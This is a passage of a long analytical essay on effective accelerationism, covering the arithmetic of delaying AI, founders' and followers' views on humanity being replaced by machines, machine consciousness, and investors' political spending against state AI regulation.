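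The case for speed would also weaken if medicine improved without superintelligence. Bostrom supposes we were confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years. Most people could then wait 50 years for a safer AI with a lower risk of dying than they now face over ten years. An accelerationist who mainly wants to save lives could push hard for narrower medical AI and be patient about other AI.

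### Slower now, faster later

Some accelerationists might accept a slower pace simply to get further. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026), an article for O'Reilly Media, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao sums up this idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a saying from military training, where recruits learn that a careful movement takes less time than a hurried one they have to repeat.

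Slowing AI development could save time overall if a serious accident would lead to a long freeze. Suppose that slowing work on the most advanced models delays progress by one year, and that a disaster short of extinction would make governments freeze the technology for twenty years. Slowing down then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of such a disaster by more than five percentage points. Accelerationists already believe that public fear held back nuclear power for half a century, so they should take the possibility of a long freeze seriously. They can reply that temporary limits tend to become permanent, and that frightened voters may demand a freeze even if nothing goes wrong. Both are possible, but neither is a reason to prefer maximum speed to a limit with a fixed end date.

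### What one more year would have to buy

Whether to wait another year depends on how much safer the AI would be at the end of it. In the survey of AI experts that Acemoglu and Lensman use, the median estimate of existential risk was about 10 per cent. A year's delay that cut the risk from 10 per cent to about 9.4 per cent would be worth it for people now alive, given today's death rate and Bostrom's assumptions about life after a successful launch. For someone who counts all future generations, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. If that chance is 0.1 per cent a year, cutting the risk to 9.9 per cent is enough to justify the delay.

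Maximum speed is therefore right if the danger from AI is already tiny. When the total risk is below about 0.7 per cent, no amount of safety work could make a full year's delay worthwhile for people now alive. Maximum speed can also be right when the danger is large, if waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it and a successful AI would soon give people centuries of healthy life. The case for speed would be stronger on any view if there were a high risk from other sources that only advanced AI could remove. Great wealth alone would not justify maximum speed unless the risk was small or people valued their hundredth doubling of income about as much as their first.

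Most accelerationists rely on the first of these conditions, since they think the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible. The cost of delay, however high, is not evidence for that estimate. Verdon can't easily rely on the second condition, that waiting achieves nothing. He wants to put off regulation until people know how AI works, so he expects them to understand it better later. If he is right, a system launched after that should be safer than one launched before.

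## Does e/acc accept the replacement of humanity?

Accelerationists who call the risk of an AI catastrophe negligible may define catastrophe differently from their critics. If machines outlived humanity and settled the galaxy, most people would call that a catastrophe. Step 6 of the founders' argument, that intelligence need not stay biological, suggests that these accelerationists might count it as a success.

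### What the founders wrote

The phrase "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" comes from a passage of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that is largely about reaching the stars. Beff Jezos and bayeslord recommend working directly on the technology for moving minds out of biological bodies, but they apply the label "post-humanists" only to "parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff)". They predict that people will one day see attachment to the human form much as we now see the belief that the Earth is the centre of the universe, and they argue that we would not exist if every ancestral species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself".

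None of this requires anybody to die, since after a fork machines could settle other stars while people went on living here. Émile Torres's December 2023 Truthdig article, *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, quotes other early e/acc writings in which Verdon and his colleagues call for policies to increase the human population and for ships to carry humanity beyond the Earth. They also describe the loss of consciousness in the universe as the "absolute worst outcome".

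Verdon is blunter in his tweets. In one quoted by Reason, he contrasts an artificial god "in the human image" with e/acc's project, "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". But he tweets in character, so the longer texts deserve more weight.

### Wanting extinction and not minding it

Different critics make three accusations against e/acc's founders, each of which needs its own evidence: that they want humanity to die out, that they don't mind whether it does, and that they accept a risk of it for the sake of progress.

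Zvi Mowshowitz made the harshest charge in December 2023, writing that Verdon supports actions that Verdon himself expects to kill everyone, and thinks this would be good. Yudkowsky similarly said that he and Verdon seemed to agree about what would happen and disagree only about whether it was terrible. The published texts don't support this charge. According to Truthdig, Verdon put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero". He also campaigns for a larger human population, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted people gone. Torres doesn't make the charge in the Truthdig article. Jacobin (2025) takes the stronger phrase "human extinctionist preferences" from Torres, but the phrase describes Silicon Valley leaders in general.

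There is much better evidence that Verdon doesn't mind humanity being replaced. Ellen Huet of Bloomberg found the movement's ideas unsettling because of his post-humanism and the view that natural selection could make AI the dominant species. The Independent also reported criticism of his "stated comfort" with machines possibly replacing biological humans. In 2026 Hsu asked him what he would say to someone who felt that nothing could make up for humans going away. Verdon said he understood the feeling and explained how evolution had produced it. He then discussed how people might learn to respect the persistence of machines, but didn't say that humanity's disappearance would be a loss.

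Later in the interview he said that people who stay biological and unchanging will "die out". Others can alter their genes quickly, perhaps with AI's help, or merge with machines, and some minds will be purely synthetic. He expects all of these to happen and says he is "at peace with all these paths". He is indifferent to whether the future belongs to humans, but he cares what happens to people now, since he wants to avoid needless suffering and hopes AI will lengthen human lives.

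When Verdon puts the risk at "near zero", he may mean the risk to life in general rather than to people. He says e/acc aims to minimise existential risk "to life itself, as a whole", and by that definition a takeover by conscious machines wouldn't be a catastrophe. Hsu offered a compromise on behalf of Verdon's opponents, which was to keep as much variance as possible while minimising the chance of things going very badly for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade". He therefore accepts whatever risk there is rather than give up any progress to reduce it.

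### How many followers agree?

Mowshowitz wrote that most accelerationists don't share the view he attributed to Verdon. He said surveys showed that "perhaps roughly 15%" of people willing to display the e/acc label on Twitter hold it.

He gave no sample size or question wording with the figure. Even with a random sample of 100 people, the true share could be anywhere between about 9 and 23 per cent. Twitter polls aren't random, and the answers to this question depend heavily on its wording. Someone who hopes to upload his mind might happily agree that biological humans will disappear, but be horrified by a question about everyone dying. The figure is also three years old. It supports the claim that the founder's view was a minority one among his followers, but nothing more exact.

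Other observers had the same impression. *Make Yourself Human Again*, a 2023 essay in the technology and politics magazine *Palladium*, sorts accelerationists into "naive optimists", who assume that AI will be good because technology always has been, and "honest extinctionists", who expect machines to replace us and see no point in resisting. It describes the optimists as less curious than the extinctionists about whether they were right.

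The label is therefore poor evidence of what any one person believes. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a growing group of "AI successionists", who think AI is humanity's rightful heir, and counts Andreessen and Garry Tan among the "tech heavyweights" who have joined them. But its evidence about the two men is mostly that they praised e/acc thinkers, used the label or invested in Verdon's company. Tan has said that he wants human abundance, which would require humanity to survive.

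Vox has better evidence from outside e/acc. In September 2025, Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held an invitation-only symposium in New York about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks, a researcher from one of the major AI companies said it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI companies had trained their models on human text, so the human spirit would live on. Other attendees may not have agreed, and one researcher's view isn't necessarily his company's. Still, he privately expressed the belief that critics accuse Verdon of holding publicly.

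### Is loyalty to humans like geocentrism?

The best reply from e/acc's founders is that morality shouldn't depend on what a mind is made of. The philosopher David Chalmers gives a strong argument for part of this. He imagines surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. You would talk and act as before, so if your experience faded, you would never notice or mention it. Chalmers finds that hard to believe and concludes that a silicon system could be conscious if it were organised like a brain. If he is right, ignoring such a mind's suffering would be as arbitrary as ignoring an animal's.

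But the comparison with geocentrism only supports giving up the belief that only humans matter. It doesn't show that humans don't matter. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, but that gave people no reason to leave it. People can want to survive without claiming a special rank in the universe, just as a mother can rescue her own child from a fire before a stranger's without claiming that her child has one. Vox makes the related point that value is always value to someone, and "we're valuable to us".

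The argument about evolutionary forks has a similar gap. We are glad that our ancestors' descendants changed, but that doesn't mean those ancestors would have been wrong to defend themselves. Most critics aren't asking for humanity to stay the same anyway. Torres points out that leading longtermists, who give priority to the far future, want to re-engineer the species too. Toby Ord, a co-founder of effective altruism, has written that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy". Vox also rejects the idea of a fixed human nature, noting that farming reshaped our jaws.

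*The Memetics of AI Successionism* gives a psychological explanation for why the idea of replacement appeals to people, partly that stories belittling humanity make its loss less dreadful to imagine. Hsu's habit of calling people "ape-like" things with small brains fits the pattern. This may explain why someone finds succession attractive, but it can't show that he is wrong, and critics have an equally obvious motive for thinking that humans are precious.

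### Survival as information

Verdon has a more technical account of what people want when they want humanity to last. He told Hsu that evolution has made us want to maximise the "mutual information" between ourselves and the future. In information theory this is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where $H(X)$ is how uncertain an observer is about $X$ to begin with, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is how uncertain he remains after seeing $Y$. Let $X$ be humanity today and $Y$ the world in a thousand years. The mutual information is high if an observer in that world could work out a great deal about us.

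Living descendants would share information with the present, but so would a good archive. One person's genome fits into about 750 megabytes. A data centre that held everyone's genome, along with every book and photograph, would share an enormous amount of information with the present even if nobody was alive to read it. The researcher who thought the human spirit would live on in AI models was taking comfort in this kind of archive. Verdon similarly says that the "bits of information" he leaves behind bring him peace about his own death. Many people feel that way about their work or their children, but they would still rather go on living.

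### Symbiosis while it pays

In 2026 Verdon said he wanted to "engineer a symbiotic outcome", in which neither people nor machines are parasites on the other. AI would improve human genes and health, and people would keep improving AI. This is a more humane goal than anything in the *Notes*, and evidence against the charge that he wants people gone.

He also argued for keeping biological brains because they are efficient. A very clever person's brain runs on about 20 watts, while he guessed that Anthropic's Mythos needs something like a megawatt, or 50,000 times as much. But Verdon's company is trying to narrow that gap, and later in the same recording he said it was hard to beat the impact of "10,000 times more intelligence per watt". An improvement that large would cut the machine's power to 100 watts, only five times as much as the brain. That would remove most of the efficiency advantage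 on which his argument rests.

Symbiosis usually lasts as long as each side supplies something the other can't get more cheaply elsewhere. The honest extinctionists in Palladium think that humans have benefited from technology because only they could supply intelligence, and that AI will end this monopoly. The essay attributes a gloomier view to Nick Land, that people will remain in the economy only for a time, as workers, nominal owners and customers. Verdon replies that trade aligns the interests of people and machines, just as it aligns those of people and companies. Trade may do this, but it doesn't guarantee people a living once machines can do all their work for less.

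A partnership can also last and leave one partner with very little. The mitochondria that power our cells descend from free-living bacteria that moved into a larger cell more than a billion years ago. Nearly every human cell depends on them. But they don't control what the body does, and they have kept only 37 genes of their own, while free-living bacteria typically have thousands. Verdon would need to describe what people would still control in his symbiosis, and what would stop machines from taking that control.

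### "Superseded" within two generations

Lumpenspace, the accelerationist who debated Shapira, openly defends succession. When asked for his estimate of doom from AI, he put the chance that nothing of value would exist at close to zero and the chance that no biological humans would exist at about 30 per cent. Shapira gave about a 50 per cent chance that everyone would be dead by 2050 and that a bad future would follow. They therefore disagree more about whether anything good will come after people than about whether people will disappear.

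Lumpenspace expects humans to be "superseded" rather than eliminated, within "two generations tops". When Shapira asked him when this would happen, he said, "I hope not too late." He explained that monkeys have very few of the qualities he values in humanity. His position goes further than anything Verdon has said.

"Superseded" sounds gentler than what the timetable implies. Even if no more children were born, hundreds of millions of today's children would still be alive in 2100, in their seventies and eighties. For no biological humans to exist by then, those people would have to die early or move into machines. Lumpenspace may have meant only that humans would no longer be the cleverest creatures on Earth, which could happen without any deaths, but he gave his 30 per cent in answer to whether any biological humans would be left.

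Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and could accept a future of uploaded people, or of digital descendants without his genes. He objects that people who accept such futures tend to "open the door too wide" and end up endorsing whatever conquers the world, even if it resembles a cancer. Lumpenspace replies that anything clever enough to win would want interesting things. This reply relies on his denial of the orthogonality thesis, without which he has no way to rule out the outcome Shapira describes.

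### Would conscious minds win?

The founders do require a successor to be conscious, and many of their opponents share this test. Bostrom has written that replacing biological intelligence with unconscious machines would be an existential catastrophe. The *Notes* dismiss this worry in one sentence, on the grounds that "zombie" intelligences would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. Since the founders regard the loss of consciousness as the worst possible outcome, the safety of step 6 depends on that claim.

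In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing. A zombie of that kind can't be at a disadvantage, because it does everything its conscious twin does. The founders must mean a machine that does intelligent work without feeling anything, and does it less well. For competition to weed out such machines, three things would have to be true:

- Consciousness changes what a mind does, since selection can't favour a feeling that makes no difference to behaviour.
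- Unconscious machinery can't do the same job as cheaply.
- The advantage shows up early enough that conscious minds still exist to benefit from it.

Some evidence suggests that consciousness makes a difference. People with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that handles vision and report seeing nothing in some or all of their visual field. In an experiment published in 2008, one such man walked down a cluttered corridor without hitting anything, so the brain can do a surprising amount without awareness. But people with blindsight rarely act on what they can't consciously see unless somebody prompts them, which suggests that awareness normally helps. It is hard to be sure, because the damage removes brain tissue along with the experience.

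The second condition is much more doubtful. Consciousness helped clever animals evolve from neurons, but engineers working with other materials may not need it, just as they built aircraft that don't flap their wings. Whether they need it depends on which theory of consciousness is right. On Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, a mind is conscious of whatever information it makes available to all its parts at once. A capable machine might need to share information this way, so this theory is the founders' best hope. On Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical wiring, so an ordinary computer could simulate a brain perfectly and work just as well while feeling almost nothing. In 2025 researchers reported tests of predictions that supporters of both theories had agreed on beforehand. The results, from 256 people, challenged key parts of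 each theory.

Even a useful trait becomes rarer if it uses too much energy. Suppose conscious machines did 5 per cent more work than zombies but used 10 per cent more energy. If each kind multiplied in proportion to the work it did per joule, a population that began evenly split would be 91 per cent zombies after 50 generations. The *Notes* don't estimate how much consciousness would add to a machine's work or its energy use. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children.

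The machines built so far don't help the founders' case much. Chess programs have beaten world champions since 1997, and hardly anyone thinks they feel anything. An accelerationist can say that chess is too narrow to count as higher intelligence. Today's language models are far broader, but nobody knows whether they are conscious. The founders posited in the *Notes* that more scale would bring about consciousness. Verdon now tells Hsu that the question of machine consciousness is only "getting closer to serious", which is more reasonable but doesn't support the earlier assurance.

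Verdon says he would "absolutely" upload himself, because he believes that an accurate enough simulation of a brain captures the person, though he admits that nobody knows how accurate it must be. If Tononi is right, an upload on an ordinary computer would behave exactly like Verdon but would not be conscious, and Verdon himself would be gone. A measure of progress based on energy would not detect this loss, so a civilisation that followed it could lose all consciousness without noticing.

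It also would not be enough for conscious minds to win. Verdon thinks pain exists because it helps organisms survive, so competition might favour conscious minds that suffer a great deal.

### Consent

Verdon's defenders say critics are hypocritical to attack step 6, because many utilitarians and transhumanists hold the same premises. This is largely true. Torres agrees that most transhumanists have no loyalty to biology either, and a utilitarian who counts only total happiness should, in principle, welcome replacing 8.3 billion people with trillions of happier digital minds.

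But someone can value such minds and still object to replacing humanity with them. A hospital that lets a patient die can't make up for it by delivering twins, however happy the twins turn out to be. The patient had a claim to her own life, and so do the people alive now. Ord, who hopes for a future beyond present-day humanity, wants people to reach safety first and then take a long time to decide what to become. That leaves room for machine descendants and gives people who don't want to be replaced a chance to say so. The AI researcher in New York who was content for humans not to survive could consent only for himself. A biologist at the same table expected AI to carry only a select group of people through the transformation, and presumably the rest wouldn't have chosen to be left behind.

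Accelerationists who believe in competition have a further reason to reject humanity's replacement. The Palladium essay accepts much of Land's picture but argues that people who devote themselves to intelligence in general lose out to people who don't, because life advances through small units that look after themselves. Verdon told Hsu that "every bit of information is fighting for its persistence". On that view, human beings who fight to stay in the future are doing what everything else does, and Verdon has no grounds for asking them to stop.

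## Does e/acc serve the interests of investors?

In his manifesto, Marc Andreessen promises that machines will keep working for people rather than replace them, so the objections to post-humanism hardly apply to him. His critics instead accuse him of presenting a venture capitalist's interests as a philosophy of human progress. They may mean that investors promote accelerationism because they profit from it, or that its claims about markets and growth are false. Evidence for one of these charges often doesn't support the other.

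### What the manifesto claims

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that "everything good is downstream of growth". An economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Births are falling in rich countries and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going forever. He wants free markets to direct it because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, no planner can gather all the knowledge scattered among buyers and sellers. He expects machines to raise wages, and he rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would turn people into zoo animals kept by the state. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he also says that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, so he calls innovation in a market philanthropic.

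One section of Andreessen's manifesto lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. VentureBeat's headline mentioned two of them, ESG (the practice of judging companies by their environmental, social and governance records) and "trust and safety" (the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on online platforms). The list also includes existential risk, sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle, as well as monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture, which critics mention less often. Andreessen denies being political or utopian, but *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) disputes both denials.

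Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Nick Land, and names Land, Beff Jezos and bayeslord among his "patron saints". In Land's account the machine uses people up, whereas Andreessen says it serves them. Both versions have much the same political effect. If technology and markets are a single machine, anyone who wants to regulate a product or tax a company looks like an opponent of progress.

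But technology often advances without markets. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite without one. Andreessen himself helped write Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular, at a federally funded centre in a public university, and he later said that private industry would have taken years longer. Private firms then quickly turned the browser into an industry. That history is a good argument for markets, but it doesn't support the claim that technology and markets form a machine that works best when governments leave it alone.

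### Old motives or a new ideology?

In Citation Needed, Molly White asks why Silicon Valley's philosophies always seem to suit the people getting rich there. She wonders where to find the former billionaires who adopted one of these philosophies and then realized they couldn't justify their own wealth. She also thinks talk of distant catastrophes and miracles distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions and badly paid work behind the scenes.

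The pattern she describes is real, but self-interest is not the only possible explanation. People who believe that technology does good are more likely to start technology companies, so some rich founders would hold that belief even if nobody changed their views to suit their finances. They have not all kept their money, either. In 2012 Andreessen and his partners promised to give at least half of their income from venture capital to charity.

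Dave Karpf, who studies the politics of the internet at George Washington University, argues that the manifesto repeats the promises technology magazines made in the early 1990s, as though nobody had tried to fulfil them since. Technology optimists have had money, admiring press and light regulation for most of the past thirty years, so Karpf thinks they should answer for the results. This is a fair demand, though the results include cheap smartphones and rapid vaccines as well as online fraud.

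Ezra Klein has more sympathy for Andreessen's aims. He co-wrote *Abundance* (2025), which argues that America has made it too hard to build houses, railways and clean power. In an October 2023 column in The New York Times, he called the manifesto "reactionary futurism". He read it as being mainly about a lost order in which a few bold men did great things and everybody else was grateful. Klein also wants faster progress and accepts much of the manifesto's economics, but he rejects its politics and thinks the public should help decide which technologies it gets.

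In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, criticizes an ideology of technological salvation that he says effective altruists and accelerationists share. In his account, the ideology treats every problem as one that technology can solve, is very profitable for the people who sell the technology, and promises an escape from all limits, including death. He thinks the promise fails because the limits are physical.

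In the manifesto, Andreessen wants to bring everybody up to the American level of energy use and then multiply that by 1,000. An American uses roughly 9 kilowatts, counting industry and transport, so 8.3 billion people would use about $7.5 \times 10^{16}$ watts, more than two-fifths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Nearly all of that energy would end up as heat, and if people used it here, the planet would warm by more than 30°C. They could move heavy industry into space, but the manifesto doesn't mention the problem. This isn't an argument against getting more energy to people who have little, but it does suggest that Meyer was right to call the document utopian.

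### TESCREAL

Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru give the widest version of the charge. The letters of TESCREAL stand for transhumanism, extropianism (an optimistic transhumanist movement of the 1990s), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue roughly as follows:

1. These movements share members, donors and ideas, and some of the ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.
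2. People from these movements founded, funded or inspired the main companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task.
3. Engineers can't test such a system properly, because nobody has defined what it is for.
4. So the companies spend enormous sums on an unsafe project, and the harm falls mostly on people with little power.

Torres counts effective accelerationism as a close relative of the seven ideologies in the acronym TESCREAL, though it isn't one of them. An accelerationist can object that this grouping lumps together people who are trying to defeat each other. Andreessen's list of enemies includes existential risk, the main concern of most longtermists. Torres can reply that opponents can share an origin, as Catholics and Protestants do, and that both sides expect AI to decide the fate of the universe.

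That answer makes TESCREAL useful for tracing where ideas came from, but much less useful for predicting what anyone will support, since two people in the bundle may disagree about whether AI laboratories should speed up or stop. Huxley's views on breeding also don't affect whether an argument about AI is true. Step 3 is the part that bears on what companies should build, and its strength doesn't depend on the movements' history. It is open to dispute, though, because people do test general-purpose things such as computers by trying them on many particular tasks.

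### Who gets the gains?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue against what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the belief that wages must rise when machines make workers more productive.

Suppose ten workers in a factory make 100 shirts a day. The owner buys machines that let two workers make 150. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 75, but the owner no longer needs the other eight, and has no reason to pay the remaining two much more if the eight would gladly take their jobs. Wages rise when new technology makes an extra worker more valuable, or when workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains.

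British history contains both outcomes. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated how output and wages changed during industrialisation:

| | Output per worker | Real wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **1780 to 1840** | up 46% | up 12% |
| **1840 to 1900** | up 90% | up 123% |

Andreessen can point to the second row, and Acemoglu and Johnson to the first. Acemoglu and Johnson think wages caught up because railways and new industries created jobs, trade unions became legal and more men got the vote. Allen's own explanation gives less credit to politics. He thought profits had to build up for decades before there was enough capital to employ everybody well. If he is right, the gains might have spread without reform, but two generations of workers would still have died before receiving them. Accelerationists who promise that abundance will come soon need a reason to expect the gains to spread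 faster this time.

Nordhaus's estimate is the best reply to the suspicion that investors will keep everything. In a 2004 working paper on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001, he found that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total value of their innovations. They got about 7 per cent at first, and the extra profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as competitors copied them. A simplified version of the sum is

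$$\text{innovators' share} = a \times \frac{\rho}{\rho + \lambda}$$

where $a$ is the initial share, $\lambda$ is the rate at which it shrinks and $\rho$ is the discount rate. With $a = 0.07$, $\lambda = 0.20$ and $\rho = 0.09$, the share comes to 2.2 per cent. The rest reaches other people, mostly as lower prices.

Nordhaus's estimate is respectable, and it would have to be far too low for investors to keep most of the value. It may be too low for AI, because his data end in 2001, before the largest internet companies made most of their profits, and because three companies lead in AI today. But even if the true share were ten times as high, other people would still get more than three-quarters of the value.

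But the manifesto concludes too much from this number. It is an average across the whole economy, and it counts only profits above the normal return on capital. It doesn't show how the other 98 per cent is divided between rich and poor, or between people who gain a cheaper product and people who lose a job. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, such as the people who breathed the fumes of leaded petrol. A ratio that counts no harms doesn't justify the word "philanthropic". A small share can also still be a large incentive, since 2.2 per cent of $50 trillion is $1.1 trillion.

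### Would different owners do better?

Some critics conclude that the problem is who owns the technology. In a 2013 manifesto for left-wing accelerationism, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that capitalism was holding technology back by using it for trivial gadgets. They wanted to take over capitalism's computers and automated factories and use them to free people from work. Benjamin Noys, the British theorist who gave accelerationism its name, opposes both the left and right versions. In *Malign Velocities* (2014), he argues that accelerationists mistake capitalism's speed for a way out of it, and turn the misery of working at a machine's pace into a fantasy of merging with the machine.

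The Chinese professor Lu Zhoulai thinks the right has stolen accelerationism from the left and may end capitalism by accident. Lu's lecture *AI技术加速，可能成为资本主义完美的爆破点* ("Accelerating AI may be the perfect point at which to blow up capitalism", 2026) compares AI with railways and electricity, which took decades to build and so gave societies time to pass laws and share the gains. In AI, a few American companies gained control of the chips, data and models within several years, while labour's share of income kept shrinking. Lu concludes that this may be capitalism's last technological revolution.

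The comparison of speeds is Lu's best point, and it fits Acemoglu and Johnson's history well. Other parts of the lecture are weaker. He says that each new AI job in America destroys dozens of old ones, but gives no source. He also says that right-wing accelerationists prescribe a basic income to keep the public quiet, although Andreessen's manifesto condemns the idea. The criticism better fits Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has paid for research on basic income. Lu's alternative is China's system, in which national strategy directs the technology. Verdon would reply that this curbs concentrated private power by concentrating even more power in the state, and Lu doesn't explain who would restrain the state.

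O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, find accelerationists' trust in markets more worrying than their trust in technology. They accuse accelerationists of wanting to run twenty-first-century technology with an eighteenth-century economic system. In their view, people can't expect AI to serve human wellbeing if they build it in an economy that serves growth. They want caps on resource use, common ownership of AI, and a preference for tools over autonomous agents.

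The paper is right that accelerationists put very little thought into new institutions. It is less convincing when it argues that people in a growth-driven economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal. Companies train models to predict text and complete tasks, and nobody trains them to raise GDP. The more modest claim that commercial pressure can make a company careless is better supported, but a military rival could put the same pressure on a country that gave up growth. The paper also relies on the view that extra income does little for people whose needs are already met, which economists dispute.

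Conservatives have their own objections. In January 2025 the religious magazine First Things published "A Future for the Family", a statement by a group of right-wing writers who fear that new technology will make families unnecessary. They want governments to favour inventions that strengthen households, such as tools that let parents earn a living at home. They think a market can supply what each customer wants and still dissolve the ties that customers depend on, which is a different complaint from saying that the gains go to too few people. Like Andreessen, they want more children, but they don't trust technology and markets to bring that about, as he does.

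### What the investors bought

Investors' political spending has made the charge of self-interest more serious. In August 2025, some of them launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on American elections. The network supports light regulation and national AI rules that would override the states' own. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. By April, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

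Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress. The rival network Public First, which Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million for him, and Fortune (2026) put the total from committees on that side at $19 million. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either company.

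CNBC counted 25 primary wins among the 28 candidates the network had backed, with one loss and two races still to come. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains why such records mislead. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network on which this one was modelled, claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

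Leading the Future mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest exception, two committees, one of them Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1 per cent to 46.7. The network also spent about $590,000 on a losing Republican in Montana and $260,000 on a winning Democrat in Florida. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the network finished the campaign with just over $20 million and that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

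The investors tried to buy influence, but their spending had little success with voters. They may still have gained some influence despite losing elections, because a legislator in a safe seat may be grateful for a donation, and others may have noticed what happened to Bores. The safety side also had interests at stake. White told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

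### One rule for fifty states

Investors had better access to the government than to voters, but they still didn't get the law they wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that November to block such regulation. In December President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

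More attempts to override state AI laws followed in 2026. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome" national standard in March. In June a Republican and a Democrat in Congress drafted a bill that would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of the year's main attempts was a statute. The bill's Democratic sponsor now wants it to set a minimum standard, so that states could keep stricter laws.

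The closest thing to a victory came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act, and in May the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. The lawsuits probably helped, but Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law since he signed it in 2024.

These campaigns are hard to reconcile with the founders' case for variance and for an archipelago of competing states. Fifty American states with different AI laws are about as close to that archipelago as the real world offers. If Colorado's law drives companies away and New York's prevents an accident, everyone can learn from the results. One would expect a movement that believed in variance to defend this experiment, or at least to regret ending it.

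Accelerationists can answer that software crosses state borders. A company can't easily run one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state ends up setting the rules for everyone, and a small company can't afford lawyers to handle fifty sets of rules. This is a real problem, and a single standard might solve it. But uniform rules could also be strict, so accelerationists who want minimal rules have to argue for that separately.

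### Friends in the White House

Verdon's praise for the Trump administration's AI policy raises the same difficulty. In September 2026, senior figures in the administration began to attack effective altruism in public, as Scribner (2026) described in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Nine days later, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* that the president's allies were casting Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the face of AI "doomerism".

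Anthropic competes with OpenAI, whose president and investors paid for much of Leading the Future, but that doesn't prove the donors asked for the attacks. The administration also had its own reasons. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) says that officials treat American leadership in technology as a matter of national security, which lets them call any slowdown dangerous without borrowing from e/acc.

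Still, a government that names a philosophy as its enemy and lets its allies single out one company's chief executive is using central power in the way accelerationists say they fear. Verdon has called for a separation between governments and AI laboratories, so he should object whichever laboratory is the target. He could defend his support as ordinary politics, since most movements back whichever party offers them more of what they want. But that defense would imply that an accelerationist's dislike of central power is one preference among several, and that he will trade it for lighter regulation when he can.

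### Does regulation protect the incumbents?

Accelerationists question their critics' motives too. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen borrowed the economist Bruce Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported it because it made them rich. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source rivals.

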